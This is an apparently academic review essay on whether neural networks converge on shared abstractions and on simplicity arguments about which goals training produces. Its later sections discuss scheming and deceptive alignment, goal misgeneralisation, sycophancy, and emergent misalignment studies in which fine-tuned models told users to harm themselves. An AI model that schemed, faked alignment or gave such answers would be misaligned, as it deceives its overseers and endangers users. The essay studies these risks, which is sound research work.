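In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) traced part of the fall in CKA to the calibration itself. The threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest effective dimensionality, which may not be the layers that match best. For example, if a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.40 and 0.25, their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.20. The larger model then ranks second, although its uncalibrated score is higher.

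Something similar happened in real models. The table gives the correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with vision models, before and after calibration.

| Family of language models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their results don't establish it either, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons used only three sizes each. The trends also depended on how they preprocessed the activity. When they rescaled it without first clipping extreme values, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84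 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The finding about neighbours is more reliable, but it too depends on analysis choices unrelated to what the models learned.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global is the wrong one, because neighbour overlap ignores distances and CKA uses them, so the two measures differ in more than scale. The paper compares models by the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. Capable models increasingly agreed on the links, but much less on their lengths. However, such a network always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that models shared were of this kind, so the result mostly repeats the earlier finding about local similarity.

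Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Using each photograph's ten nearest neighbours, Shi and colleagues found a median overlap between vision and language models of 0.091 on 256 photographs, but only 0.0085, or less than one neighbour in a hundred, on 16,384. Chance overlap falls even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so agreement rises from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. A larger set contains more photographs that resemble any given one, so the test depends on finer distinctions. Two models might both place a picture of a dog near other dogs, but near different ones. This would be consistent with the models sharing broad categories but drawing different distinctions within them.

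### Untrained networks

Shuffling the inputs tests whether two models' representations are related at all, but even untrained models can have related representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, both after training and with random weights. Average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435, so the effects of width on CKA are unlikely to fully explain the result.

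Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and that training makes them less so. Two networks given the same text can resemble each other because even random weights tend to produce similar activity for prompts with similar wording. Shuffling one model's prompts also destroys this resemblance, so a similarity score calibrated against shuffled prompts still includes it. A fair test of learned convergence needs untrained networks as a second baseline.

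Lower similarity after training doesn't show that the models learned nothing in common. Untrained networks might all group prompts by wording, while trained ones group them by meaning but differ in some details. The trained networks would then be less similar to each other, even though only they had learned an abstraction. This problem should affect comparisons of images with captions less, since a photograph and its caption share no wording.

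Usama and Chang also found that models resembled each other more on problems most of them failed (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. If models converged because they represented reality accurately, they should agree most on problems they solve. However, these are raw scores, and they depend heavily on which layers are compared. The paper reports 0.274 for layers after the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the answer would be right, but 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison.

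### The same output from a different organisation

Networks can produce the same outputs and still differ internally. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others with gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

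The network bred to draw a skull was tidily organised inside, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. The trained network drew nearly the same skull, but changing its weights distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Its organisation is called fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be one concept, such as the symmetry of the face, and entangled because unrelated concepts interfere with each other.

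Each network had to produce only one picture, so a large model trained on varied data may be better organised. The bred networks also came from a long series of human choices, which may have favoured pictures that changed in meaningful ways. Still, the comparison shows that networks with identical output can have different abstractions, and that gradient descent can fail to find a tidy solution when one exists.

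Linear networks can produce the same outputs from different representations. If a network's output is y = Wh, where h is the representation, you can double one feature in h and halve the corresponding weights in W without changing y. This changes the distances between the representations of different inputs, and may change which inputs are nearest neighbours. Braun, Grant and Saxe, whom Usama and Chang cite, proved in 2025 that what such networks compute and how they represent it can vary independently.

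Shi and colleagues tested whether training removes this freedom in linear autoencoders, which reproduce their input through a layer of features. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs matched on distances or neighbours at any finite dataset size. With weight decay, which Musat's theorem connects to short programs, pairs matched reliably given at least 4,096 examples. Starting from small weights also worked, as did forcing the two halves of the network to share their weights. The weight decay result seems to support the idea that pressure towards simplicity produces convergence, but the other two methods show that convergence didn't require a penalty on complexity.

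With enough data, weighted sums of the features could also compute the same quantities across runs, with or without weight decay. In this model, the data and the task determine which distinctions the features preserve, and the training procedure determines how the network arranges them. If an abstraction is a choice of distinctions, the runs had the same abstraction even when their distances differed. The results were less clear in networks trained on images. With 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

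### Separating compression from shared data

The models in these studies do not provide independent evidence. Many language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take. Even a vision model and a language model with no data in common both learn about things that people noticed and recorded. *An ontology of representations limits of universality* argues on these grounds that models are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it, which may not be the only way to divide reality.

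Some direct evidence suggests that data affects how much models agree. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. Disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error is. Usama and Chang cite a finding by Li and colleagues that overlap in datasets and tasks makes models more alike. The word-frequency result is also compatible with compression, since a learner with a limited number of bits gains little by describing rare words precisely.

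To separate these causes, researchers could build simulated worlds in which they know the natural latents, as Wentworth proposed, and train networks there without any human text. They would vary one thing at a time: the overlap between training sets, the sensors, the architecture, and the strength of the compression pressure, for example through noise in a narrow layer. They would also need to compare networks of equal accuracy, because a stronger pressure can make predictions worse. The possible causes predict different results:

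| Main cause of convergence | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Structure of the world | Networks with different sensors and architectures agree, even under weak compression pressure |
| Compression | Agreement rises with the pressure, and networks use the features with the shortest measured codes |
| Shared data | Agreement rises with the overlap between training sets |
| Shared architecture | Agreement falls when the architectures differ, even on the same data |

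Several causes could operate together, so the most informative cases are those in which they conflict. Researchers could train two architectures on data containing a natural latent and a shortcut that predicts equally well in training. The latent would take many bits for one architecture to learn and few for the other. They would measure each feature's description length on separate networks, as Marty and colleagues did, and predict which feature each network would use. Then they would test the networks on inputs where the latent and the shortcut disagree. If both architectures used the latent, the structure of the world would have mattered more than the latent's description length. If each used the feature with the shorter description for that architecture, compression would explain the choice, but it would lead the networks to use different features.

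## Arguments from simplicity about which goals training produces

Two networks might use the same natural latent for different purposes. A locksmith and a burglar both know what makes a lock secure, but only the locksmith wants it to hold. Similarly, a system can have an accurate concept of what people value without being motivated to promote those things.

A language model needs a concept of what people value to predict human writing well. To predict how a character in a novel reacts to a broken promise, it has to represent promises, trust and resentment. It needs the same concepts to predict a swindler's letters, which exploit what the victim values. Training rewards accurate prediction in both cases, so it doesn't teach the model to prefer the victim's interests. If a model does come to promote what people value, the cause must be something else, usually later training in which people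 or automated graders score its answers. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that people likewise have concepts of egoism and altruism but are neither completely egoistic nor completely altruistic.

Arguments about compression usually treat a goal as a separate part of a trained system, the standard by which it ranks possible actions. Joe Carlsmith, in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), discusses a toy model of this kind by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger:

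L(system) = L(world model) + L(search procedure) + L(goal | world model)

The last term is the number of bits needed to specify the goal given the world model. Among candidates that share a world model and a search procedure, the one whose goal takes the fewest bits to specify has the shortest total description.

### Goals that reuse a concept

Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) explains why the last term could be small. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so it would contain all the information about their values. But using those values as a goal would require specifying where in the simulation to find them, which would take a very long description. Locating the trees in a simulated forest would also take a very long description, but image networks often represent "tree" by the activity of one neuron, or by one direction in the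 activity of a few, so a short description can locate it.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, the kind of summary that a network with limited capacity has to use. Trees, like human values, are a jumble left by evolution. Wentworth suggests that values are part of the concept of a human in roughly the way that branching patterns are part of the concept of a tree.

Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to write out what people value. If a model already stores this as one of 131,072 concepts, 17 bits are enough to identify it. Specifying the goal of promoting that concept then takes only those 17 bits, plus whatever is needed to connect a stored concept to the system's choices.

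Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. He gave a 10–20% chance that, if they did, later training on human feedback would lead a system to pursue those values. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, and Wentworth put the overall chance at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

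Wentworth later explained that the 70% was for the natural abstraction hypothesis together with a narrower claim, that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and raised it to at least 85%. Wentworth was less certain that values themselves are natural, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. A conservationist and a timber merchant, for example, can have the same concept of a forest but want opposite things done with it. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, specific moral outlooks such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics are unlikely to be natural abstractions, but some parts of human values, and some of the things they depend on, plausibly are.

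The second estimate is low because human ratings are only a proxy for what people value. Wentworth hopes the ratings are good enough for a model to predict them using its concept of human values, but too noisy for it to learn that modeling the raters would work better. Wentworth concedes that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

This resembles the window that Marty and colleagues found between colours and watermarks. Suppose that a goal pointing to human values takes 50 bits to describe and leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty per rating, while a detailed account of the raters' habits takes 2,050 bits and leaves 0.58. The total for the raters' habits becomes shorter after 2,000 / 0.02 = 100,000 ratings. A simple habit, such as rewarding answers that agree with the user, might take only 200 extra bits to describe and save as much per rating, so its total would become shorter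 after 10,000.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of this hope, that the intended behaviour is the simplest fit to the feedback. It cites experiments by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some of the weaker models' mistakes. The strong models recovered the truth more reliably if they had first trained on related material without labels, as one would expect if that training made the right concept easier to use, but they still copied some mistakes. Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors to persist when a simple but unwanted rule explains much of the feedback, and give sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, as an example.

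### Shorter goals than the intended one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, has long argued that human values are complex. If no short formula captures them all, a goal that omits some of them can be shorter than one that includes them all and still lead to the right actions throughout training. According to their critics in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that AIs trained with methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours.

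Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that compression can favour systems with goals. A list of every turn in a long maze takes many bits to describe, while a general procedure for finding the exit takes few, so a strong enough preference for short programs could select the general procedure even if training used only one maze. Such a procedure needs a standard for success, but training checks only the procedure's behaviour, not that standard.

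Different goals can produce the same behaviour. In one example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that maximises light and one that maximises button presses therefore act identically in training. Since many goals fit the training and only a few of them match the intended one, Hubinger and colleagues expect some of the unintended goals to be shorter to describe.

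Some people who argue from simplicity give evolution as an example. Early humans could not observe DNA, so a person who cared directly about spreading genes would have needed an inborn model of genetics. Food and pain relate directly to what the senses detect, so goals about them can have short descriptions. By contrast, a language model's training text describes human values at length.

With enough varied training, a system might have to represent the full training objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two places where it could do so, its own goal and its world model. In the first case, the goal would have to contain the whole objective. In the second, the system could look up details in its surroundings as needed, and its goal could be shorter because it would only have to point to the model of the objective, just as "follow the manual" is shorter than the manual. But a system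 with an unrelated goal could use the same model to perform well until training ended, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

The two systems that look the objective up have shorter descriptions than the one that contains it in full, but they need more computing time because they have to work out the objective while they act. A training method could therefore favour a different kind of goal depending on whether it economises on description length or computing time.

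### The cost of reuse

Whether a pointer to human values is shorter than a proxy depends on how many bits it takes to reuse a stored concept as a goal. The table gives the length of each goal for three possible numbers of reuse bits. It is based on the earlier figures of 10,000 bits to write out the intended goal and 17 bits to identify the stored concept, and on an assumed 300 bits to write out a crude proxy.

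| Goal | Reuse costs 50 bits | Reuse costs 1,000 bits | Reuse costs 20,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal, written out in full | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Proxy, written out in full | 300 | **300** | **300** |
| Pointer to the concept of human values | **67** | 1,017 | 20,017 |

The pointer is the shortest if reuse takes less than 283 bits and the longest if it takes more than 9,983. So we can't tell from the complexity of human values alone whether a preference for short goals favours them.

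When reusing a concept takes fewer bits, pointing to a proxy also becomes easier. If reuse takes 50 bits and identifying the model's concept of approval takes another 10, a goal that points to approval takes 60 bits. That is 7 fewer than the pointer to human values, and the difference stays the same however many bits reuse takes. In an efficient code, identifying a concept takes 10 bits if the model uses it once in about a thousand predictions and 17 bits if it uses it once in 131,072, so which goal takes fewer bits may depend on how often training makes each concept useful.

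Training data can reverse a difference this small. If approval and human values lead to different actions in some training examples, and encoding each of these takes 0.1 more bits under the approval goal, 70 such examples are enough to cancel that goal's advantage. Examples in which both lead to the same action do not change the difference.

Carlsmith estimates that the differences in simplicity between goals are tiny. If a model has a trillion parameters (weights) and uses at most 1% of them to store at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. A model trained to be honest needs the concept of honesty whatever its goal, so a goal of honesty only has to identify that concept. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, 50 bits can identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the model.

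But the importance of a 50-bit difference depends on how training selects for simplicity. Carlsmith thinks simpler goals most plausibly help by freeing parameters for other uses, in which case saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly matter. If the probability of training producing a goal instead halved with each extra bit of the goal's length, a 50-bit advantage would multiply the odds by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way.

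A very strong preference for short goals could also give a system a goal unrelated to its training. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with that goal instead. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, partly because training changes a network step by step and may never reach the simplest goal. Goals that matter during training may be easier to reuse, but that would favour the intended goal as well as proxies.

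Neither Carlsmith nor Hubinger and colleagues measured how many extra bits a model needs to learn a goal when it can reuse what it already represents. Researchers could estimate this by adapting the method of Marty and colleagues. They would fine-tune copies of a pretrained model, each on examples that only one candidate goal explains, and record the regret for each goal. They could then predict which goal the model would follow after training on examples that fit several goals. Fine-tuning can have surprisingly broad effects, as in emergent misalignment, so the goal that takes the fewest extra bits may not be the narrowest one that fits.

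### Counting goals

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* is mainly about schemers, systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting them is that almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, while a system that behaves well for any other reason needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which so many goals could lead to scheming that we should take the possibility seriously until we have evidence against it. The argument from simplicity is less persuasive to Carlsmith than this one, because the gain in simplicity seems so small.

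In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. Nearly all functions that get those 992 right are wrong almost everywhere else, yet the network generalised. Networks can also represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples.

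Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every possibility is equally likely. A May 2026 essay, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line drawn from edge to edge across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose two random endpoints, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. Similarly, counting goals, programs or weights could give different answers about AI.

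In comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others answer that we should count the ways to set a network's weights, not the functions it could compute. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights that can each be 0 or 1. If a general rule for addition fixes 100 of them, the other 900 can take any values, so 2⁹⁰⁰ networks implement the rule. If memorising the training problems fixes 600, only 2⁴⁰⁰ networks do that, even though they may give very different answers to other problems. Networks that generalise are therefore far more common. This count also favours rules with short descriptions, since each bit a rule leaves free doubles the number of networks that implement it.

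The same calculation can be made for schemers. Let g be the number of bits needed to specify an acceptable goal, and let s be the number of extra bits that a schemer needs to reason about its training and decide when to stop behaving well. If almost any goal will do for a schemer, then

number of schemers / number of non-schemers ≈ 2^(g − s)

With g = 50, schemers are about a million times as common if s = 30 and about a million times as rare if s = 70. One commenter argues that a very capable system would already be able to plan and deceive, which would make s small. Belrose and Pope expect training to disfavour scheming, partly because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer, however, has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

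They also reject the argument from simplicity. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely outcomes, then calling schemers simple only restates that they are likely. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the same problem for learning in general. One possible answer to the general problem is that real patterns tend to be simple, but Carlsmith observes that this doesn't carry over easily to goals, because a system has no true goal to discover unless there are objective moral facts.

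The comparison with overfitting does refute the inference from "most goals are bad" to "training will probably produce a bad goal". In the comments on the May 2026 essay, its author gives another example. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, and more if the count reflects how training works.

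But accuracy on new addition problems is weak evidence about goals. A model pursuing a proxy goal, or a schemer, could also do well on new examples that resemble the training data, just as a network that detects water can classify new photographs of water birds on water. Another commenter cites a more relevant case, in which a video game agent learned to go right instead of collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in about 2% of training episodes was enough to correct this. Training examples can therefore rule out a proxy goal if pursuing it leads to different behavior from the intended goal during training. A successful schemer behaves as intended throughout training, so more examples of the same kind could not rule it out.

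Belrose and Pope also object that networks are unlikely to contain a separate goal at all. On their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and a goal is only a convenient summary of its behaviour. If they are right, the term L(goal | world model) does not correspond to anything in the network, which would undermine the hopeful argument about pointers as much as the arguments for scheming. The question of how the learned behaviour extends to new situations would remain.

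### A concept of good under strong optimisation

A goal that points to a model's concept of good is still only as reliable as that concept. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses the belief that Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic language model, learned a general and perhaps natural concept of good, and describes this as encouraging for alignment if true. But the concept might be only convergent, a product of similar training, rather than natural. It could then agree with the human concept in nearly every familiar situation but differ when a system searches hard for whatever the concept rates highest. Image classifiers already show this kind of gap on adversarial examples.

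Suppose a model's concept is wrong about one option in a million, and the model rates those options above all the good ones. If a system uses the model to pick the best of 1,024 options (10 bits of selection), there is about a 0.1% chance that a bad one is among them. A pool of 16.8 million options (24 bits) would include about 17 bad ones on average, and the system would almost certainly choose one. Testing the model on a few thousand ordinary cases would probably not reveal the error.

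Belrose and Pope describe a similar failure in a hospital planning system that generates many plans and picks the one a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick a plan in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope use the example to argue that searching harder for a simple inner objective need not produce scheming. That seems right, but the hospital still wouldn't get what it wanted. Pointing to a learned concept can fail without any deception, and a shorter pointer would not help.

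A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues from evolutionary psychology that human moral instincts are adaptations to being an intelligent social primate that cooperates in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. On this view, different human cultures would share ideas such as "good", but intelligent insects that lived in colonies of close relatives might not. Another commenter asks whether we should therefore expect language models, which did not develop as social primates, to have a substantially different concept of good.

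The essay's point about learning from human data partly answers this, since a model doesn't need a primate's history to learn a concept that humans have written about at length. A third commenter, who is more sympathetic to natural abstractions, doubts that different kinds of agents would all arrive at "good" as humans know it, but thinks the concept could still be natural for a learner that has to predict human behaviour. Systems trained on human text could then reliably form the concept even if not every intelligent system would.

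However, human text mostly describes situations that people have experienced or imagined. Several concepts of good could predict what people write about those situations equally well but differ on options nobody has considered. Those are the options a system is most likely to find if it searches much harder than people can.

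## Training experiments on how far goals and values generalise

Researchers can find out which goal a system has learned by training it where several goals lead to the same behaviour and then testing it where those goals conflict. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, the video game in the coin example above. When they moved the coin away from the right-hand end, the agent usually ignored it and still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully on its way to that end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

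Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels corrected much of this, and moving it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A maze task needed more variation. The agent had learned to go to the top right corner, where a piece of cheese always lay. When the cheese could appear anywhere in an area around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

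Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn goals that depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or that bring success more often, but they did not measure the simplicity of any goal. They inferred the goal "move right" from the agent's behaviour, and noted that other descriptions might fit, such as moving towards the wall at the end. They tested this alternative by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest scores to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had trained on the same levels but learned different substitutes for the coin, so a single ranking of goals by simplicity would not have predicted both.

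In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This is consistent with what Marty and colleagues found, that colour can take fewer bits to learn than shape, but nobody measured how many bits each took to learn in the maze. In all these games, simplicity was a plausible explanation that came after the results.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

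In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training can also change how a language model behaves in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

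*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes a control dataset in which the answers contained the same flawed code, but the users explained that they wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Models trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone did not cause the misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on bad advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance made it generally misaligned, while training on good advice about the same subjects did not. They also produced general misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each of its own answers. A score carries much less information than a full answer to imitate, so they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to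 specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

That suggestion is close to a compression reading of the effect. Suppose a model trains only on harmful medical advice. It could learn to give harmful answers in general, or to give them only when the question is about medicine. If the second rule consists of the first plus a condition, then

L(narrow) = L(broad) + L(condition)

Both rules predict the training answers equally well, but the narrow rule's condition takes extra bits to describe and saves none on the data, so the broad rule has the shorter total description. In the control dataset, the user's stated purpose already explains the flawed code, so the model doesn't need a new rule about its own character.

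This argument holds only if the narrow rule has to contain the broad one. A few coding habits, such as never checking what a user types in, might take fewer bits to describe than a change of character, and compression would then favour the narrow rule. As with pointers to human values, which rule is shorter depends on how many bits a model needs to reuse a concept it has already stored.

### The search for a narrow solution

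Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that for most combinations of model and dataset, the better a model fitted its narrow training data, the more broadly misaligned it became. They then looked for exceptions in one model trained on risky financial advice. They tried 29 learning-rate schedules, by the abstract's count, which vary the size of the training steps over time. None combined similar or lower training loss with better broad alignment. The apparent exceptions shrank when they sampled more answers, as one would expect if they were noise.

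None of the 29 schedules found a narrow solution, which suggests that training reaches a broad one more easily. This evidence is limited, because every schedule started from the same model and minimised the same loss, and none of them penalised broad changes. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) describes how Soligo and colleagues obtained a narrow solution by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. For weight changes of equal size, the broad solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one. It was also more robust to disturbance.

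This comparison is the best support for the compression reading, because small weights are one measure of simplicity. However, Musat's theorem, which links small weights to short programs, does not cover a short fine-tuning run on an ordinary network. Soligo and colleagues also compared solutions they had already trained, so they did not use weight size to predict what a model would learn.

The compression reading predicts that a model trained on harmful medical answers will learn to give harmful answers only about medicine if the data also includes enough good answers on other subjects. Suppose that this narrow rule takes 200 more bits to describe than a broad rule of giving harmful answers on every subject, but that the broad rule needs 2 extra bits to correct for each good answer. Beyond 100 good answers, the narrow rule has the shorter total. Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment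 in two stages. They took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on good health advice. Within 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.5%. It still wrote insecure code more often than a copy retrained on secure code, so it had kept more of the narrow habit than that copy while losing nearly all of the broad one. The compression reading would predict this, but a partial return to the model's old behaviour would look much the same, and Wang and colleagues did not calculate in advance how many examples the change would take.

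### An uneven spread

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the fine-tuning data, whereas a rule without any condition should affect all questions alike. The study measured how far 822 questions from a public chat site lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the original model's activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Averaging the questions in groups of up to 20 and reporting the best layer probably raised this figure, but the original models reached only −0.07 with the same settings.

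Zhang and colleagues also found that the activity each question produced in a model before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. However, they had to fit the predictor to scores from already fine-tuned models, so this was not a forecast made before training.

Bad behaviour seems to generalise more easily to new subjects than to new tasks. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). A model trained to tutor badly in one subject usually tutored badly in the others too, but misbehaved less when it had to write a critique. Part of the difference comes from the questions themselves, since it is hard to summarise a passage of mathematics in a way that is harmful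 but still makes sense. The result is compatible with the model learning a rule that has no condition about the subject, but it also means that the rule is narrower than "be harmful".

There may not be one broad rule. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles. Li and colleagues compared the directions in a model's activity that separate its misaligned answers from its aligned ones. The directions were similar for models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned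 answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues conclude that models with emergent misalignment have not adopted a general evil persona, meaning a character with consistent traits that the model plays. When they instructed models to be evil, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was only −0.08. But the correlation was −0.66 for one of the four models and 0.69 for another, so an instructed persona can also produce an uneven spread. Their results rule out a single change that all datasets cause, but not several personas, each stronger in some contexts than in others.

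### Overlapping features

The spread could also be a side effect of how networks store features. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), starts from the observation that the directions representing different features in a network overlap. If v₁ and v₂ are the directions of two features, both of length 1, and training pushes the activity a distance η along the first, then

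change in feature 2 = η (v₁ · v₂)

If the features "insecure code" and "malice" have a similarity of 0.3, a push of 10 units along "insecure code" also raises "malice" by 3 units. "Malice" rises whether or not it helps to predict the training data, so the rise is not the result of selection for a simple rule.

Minegishi and colleagues found that, in several models, features tied to misalignment-inducing data were closer to harmful features than features tied to harmless data were. Removing the training examples closest to the harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, far more than removing examples at random did.

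This explanation also involves compression, since overlap probably saves space in the representation, as Goh and colleagues suggested for neurons that respond to unrelated things. The compression reading instead concerns the length of the learned rule. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training wider networks with less overlap between features. The misalignment should then spread less if overlap is the cause, but not if it spreads because the broad rule is still shorter. However, two features may lie close together because they appear in similar texts, in which case a short description of one might also cover the other.

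Puri and Prakash use "compression" in another sense, to mean a shrinking angle between two representations. They studied reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other models. They fine-tuned one on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, teaching it to prefer the harmful answer in each pair. As a control, they taught another copy to prefer the politer of two sound answers. They also trained the language model the reward model was built from, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table gives the angle between the representations of sound and harmful answers before and after training, and how often the trained model preferred the harmful answer across eight subjects.

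| Training | Angle before | Angle after | Harmful answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, harmful medical answers | 27.6° | 3.5° | 87.6% |
| Reward model, politer medical answers | 29.6° | 4° | 9.5% |
| Language model with DPO, harmful answers | 19.0° | 51.0–56.4° | 66.8–71.2% |

Before training, the reward model never preferred the harmful answer, while the language model preferred it in 24.8% of the pairs. Narrow training made the angle collapse in both reward models, regardless of the data's content, but only harmful data reversed the preference. In the language model, the preference reversed while the angle grew. The collapse is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the reversal. A smaller angle also need not mean fewer bits, just as Adilova and colleagues found that tight clusters need not. In the reward model, the preference reversed because a rotation brought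 harmful answers closer than sound ones to the direction that the model scores as high reward.

The reward models also show that the spread can be uneven. On the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used, such as what the model would wish for, the reward model trained on medical answers preferred the harmful answer only 16.9% of the time.

### Response length and format

Some of the apparent generalisation depends on surface properties of the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, as in earlier studies. About 40 safe examples then seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the model resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When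 Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but undermined the evidence that it is quick and easy to reverse. This weakens the support that the GPT-4o result with health advice gives to the compression reading, because health advice differs from insecure code in form as well as content. A difference in text length is also easy to learn, so anyone who ranks candidate rules by description length has to include rules about text length.

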